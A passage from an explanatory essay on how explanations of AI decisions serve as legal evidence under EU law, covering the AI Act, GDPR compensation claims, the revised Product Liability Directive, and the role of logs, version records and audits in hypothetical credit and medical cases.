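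*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) compares methods with the law more systematically. A legal expert on the team grouped the AI Act's requirements, and the team translated them into properties such as faithfulness, robustness and complexity. They marked each property as mandatory, desirable or unspecified, and ranked the methods accordingly. The ranking leaves out how a bank presents an explanation, on the grounds that the law rarely prescribes this. But many of the complaints from State and colleagues' experts were about presentation, and the Court of Justice requires explanations that people can easily understand. A bank could therefore choose a highly ranked method and still send an inadequate letter.

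### Górski's case for justification

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that better charts would not solve the problem. Developers created explanation methods to improve their models, while a customer refused by a bank needs information they can act on. Sending the customer the output of these methods produces what Górski calls a "regulatory fiction", in which the bank formally complies with transparency rules but the customer gains nothing.

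The argument relies on a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, meaning how someone reached a conclusion, and the context of justification, meaning the reasons they give for it. Nobody expects judges to describe the brain activity behind their decisions. A Polish court may reject the opinion of an expert it consults, and it cannot justify a judgment merely by noting that the expert had decided the matter. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should likewise give its own reasons. Its letter would state the facts, cite the relevant legal and contractual rules, and connect them in an argument.

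Górski finds support for this in the Consumer Credit Directive, which requires lenders to explain the significance and effects of automated processing as well as its logic. European data protection guidelines also advise organisations to explain why they consider the data they use relevant. On this reading, the bank would have to tell applicant A, whose default is genuine, why one default should count for so much. Courts have had little chance to rule on this reading because the directive is so new.

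Software can already check some justifications against the law. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) used a language model to translate the eligibility rules for CalFresh, California's food assistance programme, into formal logic. A program then checked whether the reasons in a benefits notice could justify the decision under those rules and, if not, identified the rule that the notice had broken. Among 50 cases selected from public appeal decisions, they report finding violations in explanations that seemed reasonable to human readers.

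A faulty notice does not prove that the decision was wrong. A notice could also pass while giving a lawful reason that played no part in the decision, because the program that checks notices compares the stated reasons with the law and not with the system that made the decision.

Górski's proposal has the same weakness. A bank could cite an applicant's debts in a legally sound letter when the model had relied on a postcode, and someone would have to rerun the application with those facts changed to find out. *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* says such counterfactuals should show people what they could have changed to get a better result, and provide evidence that changing irrelevant characteristics, such as group membership, would not have altered the result.

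*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) recommended holding AI systems, for now, to a similar standard of explanation as people. But comparing AI systems with judges is less helpful than it seems, because a bank can rerun a model, which is impossible with a judge.

The tester should check scores as well as decisions, and change facts in combination, because a reason can count without changing the decision by itself. If the bank gives A's default as its reason, rerunning A's application with a clean record raises the score from 0 to 10, so the default did count. The bank still refuses the application because A's low income is enough by itself. A tester who looked only at the decision might therefore accuse the bank of inventing the reason.

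Górski is also working on having language models write the justifications from the case data, the output of explanation methods and a set of logical rules. Such a model could write a persuasive defence of a decision it had no part in, so it becomes more important to check independently what caused the decision. The two positions are compatible, since Górski would keep technical explanations as an input. The bank could send the customer a justification and keep the causal evidence for any court or regulator that needs to test it.

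### What a claimant has to prove

A claimant normally has to prove that the defendant was at fault or supplied a defective product, and that the fault or defect caused the claimant harm. Some laws replace fault with the breach of a particular duty. Article 82 of the GDPR, for example, provides compensation for harm caused by a breach of the regulation, including its rules on keeping personal data accurate. The Court of Justice has held that the claimant must show damage and a causal link as well as a breach. An organisation escapes liability if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

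Suppose that after the refusal B borrowed €10,000 for a year from another lender and paid €500 more in interest than the bank would have charged.

| What B must prove | What an attribution adds | What a counterfactual adds | What else B needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank used false data | It may show B which entry to check | It may show B which entry to check | Proof that B never defaulted |
| The false data caused the refusal | −30 or 0 for the default, depending on the reference applicant | With a clean record, B would have scored 60 and passed | Evidence that the officer would have followed the score |
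| The refusal cost B €500 | Nothing | Nothing | Both lenders' terms, and evidence that B could not find a cheaper loan |

The counterfactual is useful in the second row because many legal systems test causation in nearly the same way, by asking whether the harm would have happened without the wrong. It can also help the defendant. If A's default had been false too, the bank could argue that the error had not harmed A, because A would not have got the loan anyway.

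This test of causation has a well-known problem when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. If an employer wrongly reported a low income for B, a credit agency wrongly reported a default, and correcting either entry alone would still leave B below 50, each could blame the other. Courts have special rules for such cases, but no explanation method can determine which rule to apply.

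A claim that a product is defective needs different evidence. Suppose a hospital's software misses a tumour on a patient's scan. A heat map suggests that the network responded mainly to a label printed in the corner, and when an expert covers the label, the software finds the tumour. This is good evidence of what caused the miss, and suggests a design flaw. But every screening test misses some tumours, so the software's error rate across many patients is better evidence of whether it was as safe as people could expect. The claim also needs medical evidence on whether earlier treatment would have helped this patient.

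If the patient has to prove fault, it matters when the heat map was made. A developer who saw the problem a year before the injury and sold the software anyway was probably at fault. A heat map made after the injury could show how the network behaved, but not what the developer knew beforehand.

### The new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not at fault. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier in two ways.

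The first is disclosure. A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It may also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form. The directive's introductory text adds that disclosure includes documents the defendant must create by compiling or classifying evidence it already has. It is unclear whether this would oblige a manufacturer to generate a new explanation of the patient's scan.

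The second is a set of presumptions, which the defendant can rebut. The court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product fails to meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Once the claimant establishes a defect, the court must also presume causation if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.

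A further presumption applies in technically complex cases. If the claimant would still find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link after disclosure, they need only show that the one in question is likely. The introductory text specifies that, to show excessive difficulty, someone suing over an AI system does not have to explain the system's characteristics or how these make causation harder to prove. The patient could therefore succeed without any explanation of how the network read the scan. This gives the manufacturer more reason to produce an explanation to rebut the presumption, and the court should remember that a manufacturer can choose the most favourable of several explanations.

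The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used for professional purposes. Purely financial loss and discrimination do not by themselves give rise to a claim, so a person wrongly refused credit by a model has to rely on other law.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year. Claims based on fault therefore still depend mainly on each country's rules. The proposal might not have helped B, since it was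 not meant to cover harm from a human decision that merely took an AI system's advice into account. The bank could have argued that its refusal of B was such a decision because an officer had signed it.

### Logs, versions, tests and audits

Explanations are only one kind of evidence about an AI system, and often depend on other records.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
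| Explanation of one decision | Which inputs affected the output | The provider may choose the method and settings |
| Log | Which data the system used, what it returned and when | Does not show whether the data were true |
| Version record | Which model and threshold were in use | Allows a rerun only if someone kept a working copy |
| Test results | How often the system makes mistakes, and for which groups | Cannot settle what happened in one case |
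| Independent audit | What an outsider found when checking the system or its records | May cover only a sample, or an earlier version |

Suppose the bank refused B in March, retrained its model in June and received B's request for an explanation in September. If staff ran the explanation on the current model, B's recorded data might now score 52, enough for a loan. That result would be accurate for the new model but would not explain the refusal. With the March log and a saved copy of the March model, an expert could reproduce the original score of 30 and show that a clean record would have raised it to 60, so the court would not have to trust the bank's own explanation.

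Explanations can also come from records. State and colleagues describe a project by Huynh and colleagues (2021), who generated written explanations of loan decisions from audit trails, which record where data came from and how a system used them. These explanations include information that ordinary explanation methods leave out, such as how the lender collected the data. For B, a sentence such as "we received the default from this credit agency on 3 February" would identify who has to correct the entry, which analysing the model could not do.

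An auditor can use explanation methods too, but probably should not rely on them. Germany's federal information security office, the BSI, questions whether they can be used securely and reliably to assess AI products, even though they help researchers and developers. Test results and reruns give an auditor more direct evidence of how a system behaves.

Version records also matter to manufacturers. Under the product liability directive, a manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market, but not if the defect came from a software update under its control. If the hospital's software began to respond to printed labels only after an update, the case could depend on the version history.

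### Who holds the records

The organisation that must answer for a decision may not have the evidence about it. If the bank bought its model, the supplier may hold the training data and test results, while the bank may hold the log of B's application and a credit agency may hold the record of where the default came from. Górski notes that when several firms share the work of developing and using a system, each may know little about the others' parts because of technical problems, poor communication or trade secrecy.

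Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2025) point out that most research on explanation methods focuses on technical measures rather than regulatory compliance. Duties to share information are not always owed to the person affected. Some of the AI Act's transparency duties require the provider of a system to inform its deployer. These duties could help the bank get information from its supplier, but they do not entitle B to that information.

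The product liability directive has a related gap, because its disclosure duty covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. If a patient sues the software's manufacturer, the hospital may have the only log of the scan. The hospital is usually not a defendant under the directive, unless it substantially modified the software. The patient would then have to use national rules on obtaining evidence from others, or bring a separate claim against the hospital.

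Records may also be deleted before anyone asks for them. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The 2026 amendment postponed these duties along with the other main rules for high-risk systems. A claimant under the product liability directive has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. If no other rule required a hospital to keep a log, the hospital could therefore lawfully delete it long before the patient discovered the missed tumour.

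A bank can require its supplier by contract to keep every version of the model, with its test results, until claims about that version have expired. B is not a party to that contract, so B would normally have to rely on the bank to enforce it.
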